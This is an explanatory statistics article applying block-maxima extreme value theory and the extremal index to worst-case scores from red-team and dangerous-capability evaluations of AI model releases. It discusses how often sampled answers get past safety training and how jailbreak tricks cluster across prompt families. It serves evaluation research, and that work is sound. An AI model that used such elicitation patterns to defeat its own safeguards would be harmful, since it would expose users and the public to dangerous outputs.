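# Block-maxima estimates of worst-case scores across AI model releases, and what serial dependence does to high quantiles

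## Block maxima, high quantiles and model releases

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with the largest and smallest values in data, especially values more extreme than any on record. In its classical method, block maxima, the analyst divides a long record into blocks, usually years, keeps only the largest observation in each, and fits a probability distribution to those maxima. The fitted distribution gives a high quantile, a level that a maximum stays below with high probability, such as 0.95. Climate scientists and hydrologists use the method routinely. It could in principle be applied to AI models too, with each release as a block and its worst score in tests for dangerous behaviour as the block's maximum. One difficulty is that the simplest form of the method treats the maxima as independent, but developers build releases out of earlier releases.

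### Annual extremes and the limit theorem

Russell and Huang (2020), in *Modeling short-ranged dependence in block extrema with application to polar temperature data*, studied the coldest temperature of each year from 1947 to 1993 at the Faraday/Vernadsky station in Antarctica, a series of 47 values. Reversing the sign turns minima into maxima, so the same theory covers both. A year is a convenient block because it contains every season once, so annual extremes are roughly comparable.

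Suppose a block holds n independent observations with the same distribution function F. Their maximum M is at most z exactly when every observation is, so P(M ≤ z) = F(z)^n. This formula is exact but of little practical use, because nobody knows F accurately in its far tail and raising it to the n-th power magnifies the error. With n = 365, a value of F(z) = 0.9999 gives a 3.6% chance that the maximum exceeds z. If the true value is 0.9998, the chance is 7.0%.

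Ronald Fisher and Leonard Tippett in 1928, and Boris Gnedenko in 1943, showed that the limiting distribution of a rescaled maximum must belong to one family, whatever F is. The rescaled maximum is (M − b_n)/a_n, where b_n and the positive number a_n are suitably chosen and may change with the block size n. The result applies if the distribution of this quantity converges as n grows and the limit is not concentrated at a single point. It is roughly the counterpart for maxima of the central limit theorem for averages, but its guarantee is weaker because some distributions have no such limit.

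The family is the generalized extreme value (GEV) distribution:

G(z) = exp{ −[1 + ξ(z − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ) }

for values of z at which the square bracket is positive. The location μ shifts the distribution along the scale, and the scale σ, always positive, stretches it. The shape ξ governs the upper tail. When ξ is negative (the Weibull type) the tail is bounded, and no maximum can exceed μ − σ/ξ. When ξ is zero (the Gumbel type) the tail is light and has no end, and the formula becomes G(z) = exp{−exp[−(z − μ)/σ]}. When ξ is positive (the Fréchet type) the tail is heavy, and very large maxima remain plausible far out. In practice n is fixed and the analyst never learns a_n or b_n. They disappear into μ and σ, which the analyst estimates from the maxima themselves.

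A simulation in *Accounting for missing data when modelling block maxima* (Simpson and Northrop, 2025) gives some idea of how well block-maxima estimation works. It used 50 blocks of 365 values drawn from a standard exponential distribution. In theory, the maxima follow a Gumbel distribution with location log 365, or 5.90, scale 1 and shape 0. The fit to the 50 maxima gave a location of 5.87, a scale of 0.83 and a shape of 0.15. The location estimate is very close, but the shape estimate implies too heavy a tail, even with 50 clean, independent blocks, which is far more than any series of model releases is likely to offer.

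### A high quantile worked by hand

Setting G(z) equal to 1 − p and solving for z gives the (1 − p) quantile:

z = μ − (σ/ξ) · [1 − (−log(1 − p))^(−ξ)]

or, when ξ is zero, z = μ − σ · log(−log(1 − p)).

One example will recur throughout. The maxima follow a GEV distribution with μ = 0, σ = 1 and ξ = −0.1, the values that Russell and Huang chose for their simulations because a shape near −0.1 is typical of air temperature extremes. The scores lie on an abstract scale, on which 0 is simply the location of the distribution and has nothing to do with an absence of risk. For the 0.95 quantile, p = 0.05:

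- −log(0.95) = 0.0513
- 0.0513 raised to the power 0.1 is 0.743
- 1 − 0.743 = 0.257
- −σ/ξ = 10, so z = 10 × 0.257 = 2.57

The upper limit, μ − σ/ξ, is 10, far above the quantile. Even the 0.999 quantile is only about halfway to the limit. A small change in the shape parameter has little effect at the 0.95 level but a large effect at higher levels, as the following values for μ = 0 and σ = 1 show.

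| Quantile | ξ = −0.1 | ξ = 0 | ξ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 2.57 | 2.97 | 3.46 |
| 0.99 | 3.69 | 4.60 | 5.84 |
| 0.999 | 4.99 | 6.91 | 9.95 |

The simulated series above missed the true shape by 0.15, more than the distance between neighbouring columns.

### "Once in 20 blocks"

Engineers usually express a high quantile as a return level. The r-block return level is the value that the block maximum exceeds with probability 1/r in any single block, so the 0.95 quantile of an annual maximum is the 20-year return level. The annual maximum exceeds this level once in 20 years only on average. If the annual maxima are independent, the chance of at least one exceedance in 20 years is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%.

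When the blocks are years, a count of blocks is also a length of time. Dell'Aira, Cancelliere and Meier (2025) explain in *Generalizations of Langbein's Formula under Non-Stationarity, Mixed Populations, and Over- or Under-Dispersion* that hydrologists still distinguish the return period from the average recurrence interval. The return period, T, is the expected number of years up to and including the first whose maximum exceeds the level, which is 1/p. The average recurrence interval, ARI, is the expected time between exceedances, several of which may fall in one year. If exceedances arrive at random at a constant rate, the two obey Langbein's formula, 1/T = 1 − exp(−1/ARI). An event with a recurrence interval of 20 years has a return period of 20.5 years, a negligible difference, but one with a recurrence interval of one year has a return period of 1.58 years.

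Model releases do not arrive at regular intervals, so blocks defined by release do not correspond to fixed periods of time. OpenAI reported in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy for tracking severe risks, that it could develop and deploy better models "more often than ever". Twenty releases take a decade at two a year, but only 20 months at one a month. Converting a 20-release return level into years therefore requires a separate forecast of how many releases there will be.

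A trend is a bigger problem, because the return level presupposes a stationary series, one whose joint distribution is the same at every point. *Modeling space-time trends and dependence in extreme precipitations of Burkina Faso* (2021) calls the concept "very ambiguous" once the distribution drifts, since two definitions that used to agree no longer do. The m-block return level can be defined as the level at which the expected number of exceedances in m blocks is one, or as the level for which the expected wait until the first exceedance is m blocks. Suppose the maxima in the running example are independent and their location starts at 0 and rises by 0.1 with each later release. Without the drift, 2.57 is the 20-release level by both definitions. With it, the expected wait for that level falls to about 9 releases, while the expected number of exceedances passes one only at the eleventh.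 Starting the count later would shorten both figures, because under a trend the return period depends on the starting point, as Dell'Aira and colleagues show. For releases, it is safer to use the 0.95 quantile of a particular release's maximum, which stays well defined even when the distribution drifts.

### The release as a block

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could enable severe harm, such as by finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities or helping to build a weapon. Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* that the results should inform decisions about training, deployment and security. People who make those decisions care more about the worst case than the average because one success may be enough to cause the harm.

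OpenAI's deployment decisions depend on the most a model might be able to do. Its framework calls for measuring "the full extent of model capabilities" before deployment. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 2026), the company announced that it could not rule out cyber capabilities at "Critical", the higher of the framework's two thresholds, for Astra, then an upcoming model. A typical score would have been little help because the decision depended on what OpenAI could not rule out.

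When block maxima are applied to AI, the release replaces the year as the block. The observations are the scores of individual prompts, tasks and repeated attempts. The block maximum is the worst-case score, which is the highest risk or dangerous-capability score that testers record for the release, with higher meaning worse. Parts of this approach already exist. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines the "worst-query risk" as the largest elicitation probability among n queries, where a query's elicitation probability is the chance that it elicits a specified unwanted behaviour from the model. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) scores each task by how close the model comes to failure and forecasts the tail of those scores with extreme value theory. Both papers study extremes across many queries or tasks put to one model. Treating releases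 as blocks adds a second level, at which all of a model's test scores are reduced to one number, their maximum.

A model's worst-case score depends on how many attempts the testers make. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to several safety-trained models. When Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, gave its single most predictable answer to each request, 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful reply. After 10,000 sampled answers per request from the same model, 74.0% had produced at least one. Published evaluations use far fewer attempts. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) notes results in the form "pass@5", which counts a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds and is therefore already a maximum over a block of five.

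Years have 365 days, or 366, but releases have no standard number of attempts. Simpson and Northrop worked out what unequal blocks do to the GEV distribution. If a full block has n observations and a particular block has only m of them, then for non-zero ξ the location and scale become

μ(m) = μ + (σ/ξ) · [(m/n)^ξ − 1] and σ(m) = σ · (m/n)^ξ

with the shape unchanged. In their simulation, deleting half the data at random lowered the fitted location from 5.87 to 5.12, and with it the 20-block return level from about 8.98 to 8.04. In the running example, a release that undergoes half the standard number of attempts has a 0.95 quantile of 2.04 instead of 2.57, and with a tenth of the attempts the figure is 0.65. An analyst who overlooked this would take light testing for safety. The correction assumes independent observations and gaps that have nothing to do with the missing values. Neither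 assumption suits a red team (testers who play the attacker) that drops unpromising lines of attack and presses on with the others.

Even a diligent team may miss the true maximum. OpenAI's framework treats any one-time attempt to draw out a model's capabilities as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". The commentary site AI Lab Watch, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, quotes this line and objects that the point of such tests is to find an upper bound. The recorded block maxima therefore sit at or below the true maxima, by an amount that may differ from one release to the next.

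### Two places where dependence can enter

Cold days come in spells, so the 365 daily temperatures in a year are not independent. Scores within one release are not independent either, because testers often write several versions of one prompt, and a trick that defeats a model's safeguards on one task may well defeat them on a dozen others. This dependence lowers the effective number of observations in a block. The limit theorem still holds if the series is stationary and the dependence fades quickly enough. The extremal index θ, a number between 0 and 1, measures the reduction in effective observations.

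Dependence can also occur between blocks, so that one maximum helps predict the next. Russell and Huang found signs of this in the Antarctic series, where extreme cold in one year made extreme cold more likely the following year, though the effect had almost vanished at a lag of two years. They modelled it by letting each maximum depend directly only on the one before, using the bivariate logistic model to link the pair. Meteorologists can remove some of this dependence by choosing block boundaries well. Simpson and Northrop advise placing the breaks so that maxima tend to fall near the middle of a block, and the Arctic series that Russell and Huang also analysed is divided by winter, which keeps a cold spell over New Year inside one block. An analyst of model releases can't choose the boundaries this way, because the releases themselves set them. The dependence between these blocks comes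 from the weights, training data or safety training that a model takes over from earlier ones.

The marginal quantile is the high quantile of a block maximum when the previous maximum is unknown, and the conditional quantile is the high quantile of the next maximum given the last one. If the maxima are independent, the two quantiles are equal, and in the running example both are 2.57. If the maxima are dependent, the marginal quantile is still 2.57, but the conditional quantile changes with the latest score. Russell and Huang therefore refer to a 20-year return level for independent maxima and a "conditional 0.95 quantile" for dependent ones. A regulator who wants one threshold to hold for many future releases needs the marginal quantile, while a developer who has last month's score and is about to test the successor needs the conditional one.

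## Dependence among scores inside one release: the extremal index

Suppose testers make 1,000 attempts on one release, and each attempt has a 0.2% chance of scoring above some high level u. On average, two attempts exceed u. The release's worst-case score stays at or below u only if no attempt exceeds it. If the scores are independent, the chance of this is about exp(−2), or 14%. Now suppose that high scores come in batches of ten, because a trick that works on one prompt also works on nine close variants of it. The average is still two, but roughly one in five sets of 1,000 attempts now produces a batch of ten, and the rest produce no scores above u. The chance of no exceedance rises to about exp(−0.2), or 82%. Batching changes the distribution of the maximum even though the distribution of a single score stays the same.

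Leadbetter (1982), in *Extremes and Local Dependence in Stationary Sequences*, worked out what such clustering does to the classical theory. Let n be the number of scores in a block and F the distribution function of a single score. Let the level u rise with n so that the expected number of exceedances, n(1 − F(u)), approaches a fixed number x. The sequence has extremal index θ if, for every positive x,

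P(maximum ≤ u) → exp(−θx)

as n grows. Independent scores have θ = 1. In the example above x is 2, and the batches of ten give θ = 0.1.

### Why a single number is enough

Leadbetter's proof divides a long series, with x expected exceedances of u, into k stretches with x/k expected exceedances each. If the stretches are nearly independent, the chance that the whole series stays below u is the k-th power of the chance for one stretch. The only decreasing functions of x with this property for every k are exponentials, so the chance is e^(−θx) and clustering can change only the rate θ. The rate cannot exceed 1, because the chance of at least one exceedance is never larger than the expected number of exceedances.

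The stretches are nearly independent only if long-range dependence is weak, and Leadbetter's mixing condition, D(u_n), makes this precise. For any two groups of scores separated by a gap, the chance that both stay below u must be close to the product of their separate chances. The difference must vanish as the series grows, for some gap that is negligible relative to the series length. The condition does not limit dependence between neighbouring scores. Even at long range it concerns only whether scores stay below one high level, so it is much weaker than the usual mixing conditions. A sequence can satisfy it and still have no extremal index, or have θ = 0, which means its clusters have infinite average size. Leadbetter cites examples of both.

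When θ is positive, 1/θ is the average size of a cluster, meaning the average number of exceedances in a short stretch that contains at least one. The maximum of n dependent scores is also distributed approximately like the maximum of θn independent ones. Carl, Padoan and Rizzelli (2025), in *Asymptotic theory for the likelihood-based block maxima method in time series*, use this approximation, replacing F(u)^n with F(u)^(θn).

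An example in *A Sliding Blocks Estimator for the Extremal Index* (Robert, Segers and Ferro, 2008) illustrates both interpretations of θ. Each score is the larger of two neighbouring values in a sequence of independent Ws. Every very large W therefore appears as two successive scores, so clusters have size two and θ = 1/2. Comparing maxima gives the same value for large n, because the maximum of n scores is the maximum of n + 1 Ws, whereas the maximum of n independent scores with the same distribution would be the maximum of 2n Ws.

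### What θ does to the GEV distribution

Let G be the GEV distribution of the actual maximum, with parameters μ, σ and ξ. Let G_ind be the distribution that the maximum would have if the scores were independent but individually unchanged. The definition of θ gives G = G_ind^θ, so G_ind = G^(1/θ), or

G_ind(z) = exp{ −(1/θ) · [1 + ξ(z − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ) }

The factor 1/θ can move inside the square bracket, where it becomes θ^ξ. Rearranging the bracket gives another GEV distribution, with

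σ_ind = σ · θ^(−ξ) and μ_ind = μ + (σ/ξ) · [θ^(−ξ) − 1]

and the same shape ξ. (When ξ is zero, σ does not change and μ_ind = μ − σ · log θ.) Dependence within a block therefore shifts and stretches the distribution of the maximum but leaves the type of tail alone. If the tail has an upper limit, the limit stays where it was. The formulas are those of Simpson and Northrop for blocks with missing data, with θ in place of the fraction of observations present. Clustering with θ = 0.5 lowers a maximum exactly as much as losing half of an independent sample.

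In the running example, μ = 0, σ = 1 and ξ = −0.1. Suppose that these describe the actual maxima and that θ = 0.5:

- 0.5 raised to the power 0.1 is 0.933, so σ_ind = 0.933
- μ_ind = −10 × (0.933 − 1) = 0.67
- the 0.95 quantile is 0.67 + 0.933 × 2.57 = 3.07

The true quantile is 2.57. An analyst who knows the exact distribution of single scores but assumes they are independent gets 3.07. The worst-case score exceeds 3.07 with probability 2.5%, or about once in 40 releases rather than once in 20.

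The size of the error depends on the shape parameter as well as on θ. If the actual maxima have μ = 0 and σ = 1, the 0.95 quantile calculated assuming independence is as follows.

| True θ | ξ = −0.1 | ξ = 0 | ξ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no error) | 2.57 | 2.97 | 3.46 |
| 0.5 | 3.07 | 3.66 | 4.42 |
| 0.2 | 3.67 | 4.58 | 5.81 |
| 0.1 | 4.10 | 5.27 | 6.94 |

With clusters of ten and a slightly heavy tail, the estimate is twice the true value.

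### When the correction is needed

An analyst who fits a GEV distribution directly to a series of maxima does not need to adjust for θ. Those maxima came from clustered scores, so the fitted location and scale already include the effect of θ. In Carl and colleagues' formulas, the return level is a quantile of the fitted distribution, and θ does not appear. Correcting such a fit for θ would count the clustering twice and push the quantile too low.

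Someone who extrapolates from individual scores to a maximum will overestimate it if the scores cluster and they assume independence. An evaluator with only one release to study has to extrapolate, as do forecasters like Jones and colleagues, who use a sample of queries to estimate the worst score among a much larger number.

The error reverses when an evaluator uses a fit to maxima to estimate the chance that a single attempt exceeds a level. Suppose each maximum is the largest of 1,000 scores, and the fit gives a 0.0513 chance that a maximum exceeds 2.57. If the scores were independent, the chance for a single attempt would be 0.0513/1,000, or about 1 in 19,500. With θ = 0.5 the right divisor is 500 and the chance is about 1 in 9,700, so ignoring clusters makes individual failures look half as common as they are.

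### Storms, and an index that changes with the level

Offshore engineers have measured this error. High waves persist for hours, but a structure needs to fail only once in a storm. *The Effect of Serial Correlation in Environmental Conditions* (Mackay, de Hauteclocque and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a 100-year record in which waves exceed 10 metres for several hours, all during one storm. Anyone who treats each hour as a separate event will conclude that such waves occur several times a century, although the record contains only one such storm.

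They built a synthetic record of about 30,000 years from 50 years of hourly North Sea data, long enough to compare the two calculations at high levels. Ignoring the correlation between hours raised the estimated one-year wave height by more than 2 metres and the 100-year height by about 1 metre. For wind speed, the error fell from about 1.7 metres per second at one year to 0.1 at 100 years, because the wind peaks had a shorter upper tail. They also simulated rolling and hull bending for eight ships in three sets of sea conditions. Errors in the 25-year response exceeded 50% in some cases and came close to 100% in the worst, but were close to zero for responses with short tails.

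A single θ cannot describe errors that shrink as the level rises, so Mackay and colleagues define an index for each level, equal to the return period calculated under independence divided by the true return period. If the calculated period is 10 years and the true one is 20, the index is 0.5. In simulated storms with a clear upper limit (ξ = −0.2) and sharp peaks, the index rose towards 1, because near the limit only the peak hour of a storm can exceed the level. With ξ at 0 or 0.1, it settled below 1. Heavy tails thus lower the index and also enlarge the error for any given index.

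This makes the constant θ = 0.5 a simplification in the running example, where ξ = −0.1. If each cluster has one clear highest score, θ should rise with the level, and the correction should fade. The argument fails for a group of prompts that all earn the top mark on a capped scale, because the group has no single highest score.

The level also matters when the limiting index is exactly 1. Leadbetter shows that normally distributed sequences have θ = 1 even if their correlations die away fairly slowly. If each value in such a sequence has a correlation of 0.8 with the next, and the correlation decays geometrically after that, direct calculation shows that a value above the 0.95 quantile is followed by another about half the time. At the 0.999 quantile, this still happens about a quarter of the time. Under independence, the figures would be 5% and 0.1%. The clusters disappear in the limit,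 but only far beyond any level that a finite test could reach. Mackay and colleagues quote Coles's textbook on extremes, which warns that an index of 1 means only that dependence fades in the limit, and that dependence may still matter at the levels relevant to a particular application.

### Estimating the index

Most estimators of θ start by choosing a high threshold and marking the scores above it. The blocks estimator then divides one release's scores into short blocks, counts each block with an exceedance as one cluster, and divides the number of clusters by the number of exceedances. Suppose a release has 20 scores, and numbers 3, 4, 5, 12 and 14 exceed the threshold. Blocks of five give two clusters, so the estimate is 2/5 = 0.4. Blocks of four give four clusters, so the estimate is 4/5 = 0.8.

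The runs estimator ends a cluster after a set number of consecutive scores below the threshold. If one such score is enough, the series has three clusters and the estimate is 0.6. If two are needed, scores 12 and 14 fall into the same cluster and the estimate drops to 0.4. The intervals estimator doesn't require this choice because it uses the waiting times between exceedances. Many very short waits mixed with a few long ones indicate clustering.

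The sliding-blocks estimator of Robert and colleagues moves a window along the series one score at a time, so the windows overlap. It takes minus the logarithm of the share of windows without an exceedance and divides it by the average number of exceedances per window. In simulations with 10,000 values, overlapping windows always gave smaller standard errors than separate blocks. *Weak Convergence of a Pseudo Maximum Likelihood Estimator for the Extremal Index* (Berghaus and Bücher, 2016) analyses an estimator by Northrop that needs no threshold, only a block length, because it uses the rank of each block's maximum among all the observations. Its sliding version beat the other blocks estimators in the paper's simulations and was competitive with the runs and intervals methods.

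All of these estimators are prone to bias. Drees (2018), in *Bias correction for estimators of the extremal index*, simulated a heavy-tailed series with a true θ of 0.4. The blocks and runs estimates drifted steadily as the threshold changed, with no stable range to justify choosing one value. Drees's correction combines estimates from many thresholds to cancel the leading part of the bias, and the corrected estimates were almost constant across thresholds. *Estimation of cluster functionals for regularly varying time series* (2021) reports heavy bias in runs estimators of θ in particular. In the comparison in *Method of moments estimators for the extremal index* (2019), no single estimator was best across all the models.

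Robert and colleagues found that blocks estimators tend to overestimate θ. This understates the clustering, so the corrected quantile is still too high. They also applied their estimators to large daily losses on the FTSE 100 share index between 1968 and 2001, and the result shows that θ can remain uncertain even with more than 30 years of daily data. Their estimate was about one third, roughly half the value from an earlier study of the same series. The average cluster of bad days therefore lasts about three days by their estimate and about one and a half by the earlier one.

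### Prompts have no order in time

The extremal index is harder to estimate for a set of test prompts than for a storm record, because hours have a natural order and prompts usually don't. Shuffling the prompts leaves the worst-case score unchanged, but it scatters related prompts and makes their exceedances look isolated. A runs or intervals estimate from a shuffled list can therefore be near 1 even when scores on related prompts are dependent. These estimators and sliding blocks all rely on the order of the list, so they are of no use here.

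Clusters have to be defined by similarity instead. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) gives a workable definition, in which a cluster is one distinct prompt with its paraphrases and every response generated from it. The responses share the prompt's topic and difficulty, so their scores are correlated. In one of that paper's test sets, 195 prompt identifiers reduce to 75 clusters. In another, treating each response as independent would have inflated the effective sample size more than a hundredfold.

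With families of prompts in place of stretches of time, the central idea of θ survives. Suppose the families are independent of one another, equally large and alike in distribution. The chance that the maximum stays below u then depends on how many families contain an exceedance, and at high levels

θ(u) = 1 / (average number of exceedances in a family that has at least one)

This is Leadbetter's cluster-size formula, which does not depend on time. The blocks estimator can also be used here. If 120 prompts exceed the threshold and they belong to 40 families, the estimate is 40/120, or one third. Family size limits how small θ can be, so with ten prompts in each family, θ cannot be below 0.1.

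Published results often lack the counts that this calculation needs. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) discusses the model card for Claude 2, an early Anthropic model. The card reports that 4 of 328 prompts drew a response more harmful than a standard refusal. Testers had sampled five responses to each prompt, and for one of the four prompts, about half of the responses were bad. The card does not give the total number of bad responses, which could be from a handful to nearly 20, so θ might be almost 1 or not much above 0.2.

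It is also hard to draw the boundaries between families. In *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2025) grouped prompts automatically by the similarity of their embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning) and estimated the number of groups from the data. On four sets of attack prompts, they found that the usual practice overstates the number of independent prompts by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. On one of the four sets, human labels predicted held-out results less well than one of the automatic groupings did, which suggests that some families have no sharp boundary.

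Work on clustered evaluations mostly concerns averages, and the factors by which it reduces the effective number of questions measure something different from 1/θ. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that clustering tripled the standard error of the mean score on a reading test with several questions per passage, which is like dividing the number of questions by nine. Kaur uses the standard formula for this factor, the design effect, 1 + (s − 1)ρ, where s is the family size and ρ the correlation between scores in a family. With s = 10 and ρ = 0.1, it is 1.9.

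The extremal index θ depends only on whether the highest scores occur together. Suppose prompts come in families of ten, and scores within a family vary independently except when a rare trick defeats the model's safeguards on all ten prompts at once. The correlation is small and the design effect is close to 1, yet θ is near 0.1. If scores are instead normally distributed with a correlation of 0.8 within each family, the design effect is 8.2, but θ tends to 1 as the threshold rises. To estimate θ, an evaluator has to count exceedances by family, at the highest threshold that still leaves enough exceedances for an estimate.

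The mixing condition does not carry over, because it relies on a distance between observations that can grow. Independence between families has to replace it, but some influences affect every family. A weak set of tools for the model or a lenient grader lowers all the scores in a release together, and regrouping the prompts does not remove this effect. These influences count as differences between releases. The assumption of identical distributions is also doubtful, because some families are much more dangerous than others and may produce nearly all the exceedances.

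The last loss is that θ depends largely on how the test was built, whereas for waves it is a property of the sea, and next century's storms will probably cluster much as the last century's did. Testers who add nine paraphrases of every prompt lower θ without changing the model. Correcting for θ gives the right forecast for another test built in the same way, but users and attackers may not draw their prompts from the same few families. If their attempts are more varied, the maximum in use will be higher than the corrected figure. Kaur notes that clustering always makes a result with no harmful outputs more likely, so a clean result from 1,000 prompts in 100 families is weaker evidence of safety than one from 1,000 unrelated prompts.

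## Dependence between successive maxima: the logistic Markov model

The worst-case scores of successive releases are dependent because of what the models share. The extremal index of a single release's scores does not measure this dependence.

Analysts of weather data usually deal with correlated maxima by choosing a longer block. *How long should a block be?* (2026) explains that the maxima of longer blocks are closer to independent, and that the effect of serial dependence vanishes as the blocks grow. But merging releases in pairs would halve an already short series, and a developer about to test one model has little use for the maximum across two. Russell and Huang keep the blocks as they are and model the dependence instead.

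### A joint distribution for two neighbours

Their model separates the distribution of each maximum from its dependence on the one before. Every maximum z keeps its GEV distribution, and the first step converts it to

x = [1 + ξ(z − μ)/σ]^(1/ξ)

which equals −1/log G(z). Whatever the parameters are, the converted maximum has the unit Fréchet distribution, P(X ≤ x) = exp(−1/x). In the running example, with μ = 0, σ = 1 and ξ = −0.1, a score of −1.16 (the 5th percentile) becomes 0.33, the median score of 0.36 becomes 1.44, and 2.57 (the 95th percentile) becomes 19.5. If the series has a trend, μ can take a different value for each release, and the conversion then removes the trend before the dependence comes in.

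The second step joins neighbouring maxima X and Y with the bivariate logistic distribution:

P(X ≤ x, Y ≤ y) = exp{ −(x^(−1/α) + y^(−1/α))^α }

The logistic parameter α lies between 0 and 1. At α = 1 the formula factors into exp(−1/x) · exp(−1/y), so the maxima are independent. As α approaches 0, the formula approaches exp{−max(1/x, 1/y)}, so in the limit the two maxima are always equal. As y goes to infinity, the formula approaches exp(−1/x) for any α, so α does not affect the distribution of a single maximum.

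Tail dependence χ follows from setting x and y to the same high level u. The chance that a single maximum exceeds u is about 1/u. The chance that both stay below is exp(−2^α/u), so at least one exceeds u with probability of about 2^α/u. The chance that both exceed it is therefore about (2 − 2^α)/u, and dividing by 1/u gives

χ = 2 − 2^α

For α = 0.7, χ is 0.38, so when one maximum exceeds a high level, the next also exceeds it about 38% of the time, however extreme the level.

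Statisticians also call this dependence structure the Gumbel copula. A copula is a function that joins marginal distributions into a joint one. *Key characteristics of the Gumbel copula* uses 1/α as the parameter and notes that the copula is max-stable, which means that the largest values of each component, taken over many independent copies of the pair, have the same dependence as the original pair. This property makes the logistic form a natural candidate for maxima, but not the only one. The limit theorem leaves only three parameters to estimate for a single maximum. *Extreme Values*, a draft textbook by Smith and Weissman, explains that no family with a finite number of parameters covers every possible dependence between two maxima, so analysts pick a convenient subfamily.

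### From pairs to a series

Russell and Huang extend the pair to a whole series with a first-order Markov assumption: once the last maximum is known, earlier ones add no information about the next. The density of n maxima is then the product of the densities of all neighbouring pairs, divided by the densities of the maxima that appear in two pairs:

L(μ, σ, ξ, α) = J · [f(x₁, x₂) · f(x₂, x₃) ⋯ f(xₙ₋₁, xₙ)] / [f(x₂) ⋯ f(xₙ₋₁)]

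Here f(x) = exp(−1/x)/x² is the density of one converted maximum. With S = x^(−1/α) + y^(−1/α), the density of a pair is

f(x, y) = (xy)^(−1/α − 1) · S^(α − 2) · (S^α + 1/α − 1) · exp(−S^α)

The factor J, the product of x^(1 − ξ)/σ over all n maxima, converts the result back to the original GEV scale. It must be kept because it depends on the parameters. The analyst chooses the values of μ, σ, ξ and α that maximize L. Fixing α = 1 gives the ordinary fit to independent maxima.

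All the information about α comes from neighbouring pairs, most of which consist of two ordinary maxima. The Antarctic series has 46 pairs, and a developer with 12 releases has 11. *Modelling Time Series Extremes* (Chavez-Demoulin and Davison, 2012) describes a stricter method for individual observations, in which the likelihood uses the extreme value model only above a high threshold and treats everything lower as censored. Block maxima are too scarce for this, so the estimate of α mostly reflects how ordinary maxima move together, and the formula extrapolates that dependence to the extreme ones.

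### The next maximum given the last

To get the conditional quantile, one needs the distribution of the next maximum Y when the last, X, is known to be x. Russell and Huang wrote that they had found no closed form for this step. The distribution function does have one, and it takes a single differentiation. Differentiating the joint distribution with respect to x gives

exp(−S^α) · S^(α − 1) · x^(−1/α − 1)

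and dividing by f(x) turns this into a conditional probability. Taking x^(−1/α) out of S makes the loose powers of x cancel, leaving

F(y | x) = exp{ 1/x − (x^(−1/α) + y^(−1/α))^α } · [1 + (x/y)^(1/α)]^(α − 1)

At α = 1 this is exp(−1/y), which does not depend on x, and as y grows it tends to 1, as it should. Smith and Weissman print the same function on a logarithmic scale, but with a sign reversed in the exponent, so their version would exceed 1 for very low y.

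The quantile still needs a numerical search, but an easy one, because F(y | x) rises steadily with y. Take α = 0.7 and a last score of 2.57, so that x = 19.5:

- at y = 69.1, the exponential factor is 0.994 and the bracketed factor is 0.955
- their product is 0.950, so 69.1 is the conditional 0.95 quantile on the Fréchet scale
- on the score scale it is 10 × (1 − 69.1^(−0.1)) = 3.45

The same search from other starting points gives the following values. The last column shows how often the next maximum exceeds 2.57, its marginal 0.95 quantile.

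| Last score | Percentile of last score | Conditional 0.95 quantile | Chance that next exceeds 2.57 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.16 | 5th | 1.47 | 0.7% |
| 0.36 | 50th | 2.03 | 1.9% |
| 2.57 | 95th | 3.45 | 21% |
| 4.99 | 99.9th | 5.54 | 82% |

The final column averages 5% over the distribution of the last score. After a median score, the conditional quantile is well below the marginal quantile of 2.57, because the marginal quantile also covers releases that follow a very bad one. The two quantiles are equal when the last score is about 1.4, the 79th percentile of its marginal distribution.

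### The Gaussian alternative

Zhu, Liu and Lund (2019), in *A likelihood for correlated extreme series*, had already modelled the same Antarctic station and estimated the correlation between successive annual minima at about 0.46. They too keep a GEV distribution for every year, but they model the dependence with a Gaussian copula. In effect, they convert each maximum to the normal score with the same percentile, model the scores as a correlated series, and convert back. Ning and Bloomfield (2017) also combine a Gaussian copula with exact GEV distributions, but their maxima depend on a hidden Gaussian state.

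The Gaussian copula has χ = 0 whenever the correlation is below one. In *Bivariate Extreme Statistics, II* (2012), de Carvalho and Ramos attribute this result to Masaaki Sibuya. Because χ is the same for correlations of 0.9 and 0.1, extreme value statisticians also use a second measure, χ-bar, which equals the correlation for a Gaussian pair.

A fair comparison needs two models with similar dependence between ordinary maxima. Kendall's tau measures how consistently two variables rank together across their whole range. In the logistic model it is 1 − α, or 0.3 at α = 0.7. A Gaussian copula has the same tau when its correlation is 0.454, almost exactly the Antarctic figure. The two models then give the following probabilities that the next maximum exceeds a level when the last one did.

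| Level | Logistic, α = 0.7 | Gaussian, correlation 0.454 | Independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 quantile | 40% | 22% | 5% |
| 0.99 quantile | 38% | 11% | 1% |
| 0.999 quantile | 38% | 4% | 0.1% |
| Limit | 38% | 0% | 0% |

The Gaussian and logistic models give similar conditional 0.95 quantiles unless the last score is an outlier. After scores at the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles, the quantiles are 1.23, 2.29 and 3.50 under the Gaussian model and 1.47, 2.03 and 3.45 under the logistic model, so the Gaussian model is the more cautious of the two after a median score. After a score of 4.99, the 99.9th percentile, the quantile is 4.61 under the Gaussian model and 5.54 under the logistic model. If that score is the worst in the series, a developer using the Gaussian model would conclude that the next release will very probably score lower, while one using the logistic model would have to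 set the safety margin above the record.

A short series has too few high maxima to distinguish a 40% chance of a repeat from a 22% chance. We would expect only two or three of 47 annual maxima to lie above the 0.95 quantile, and only one in a series of 20 releases.

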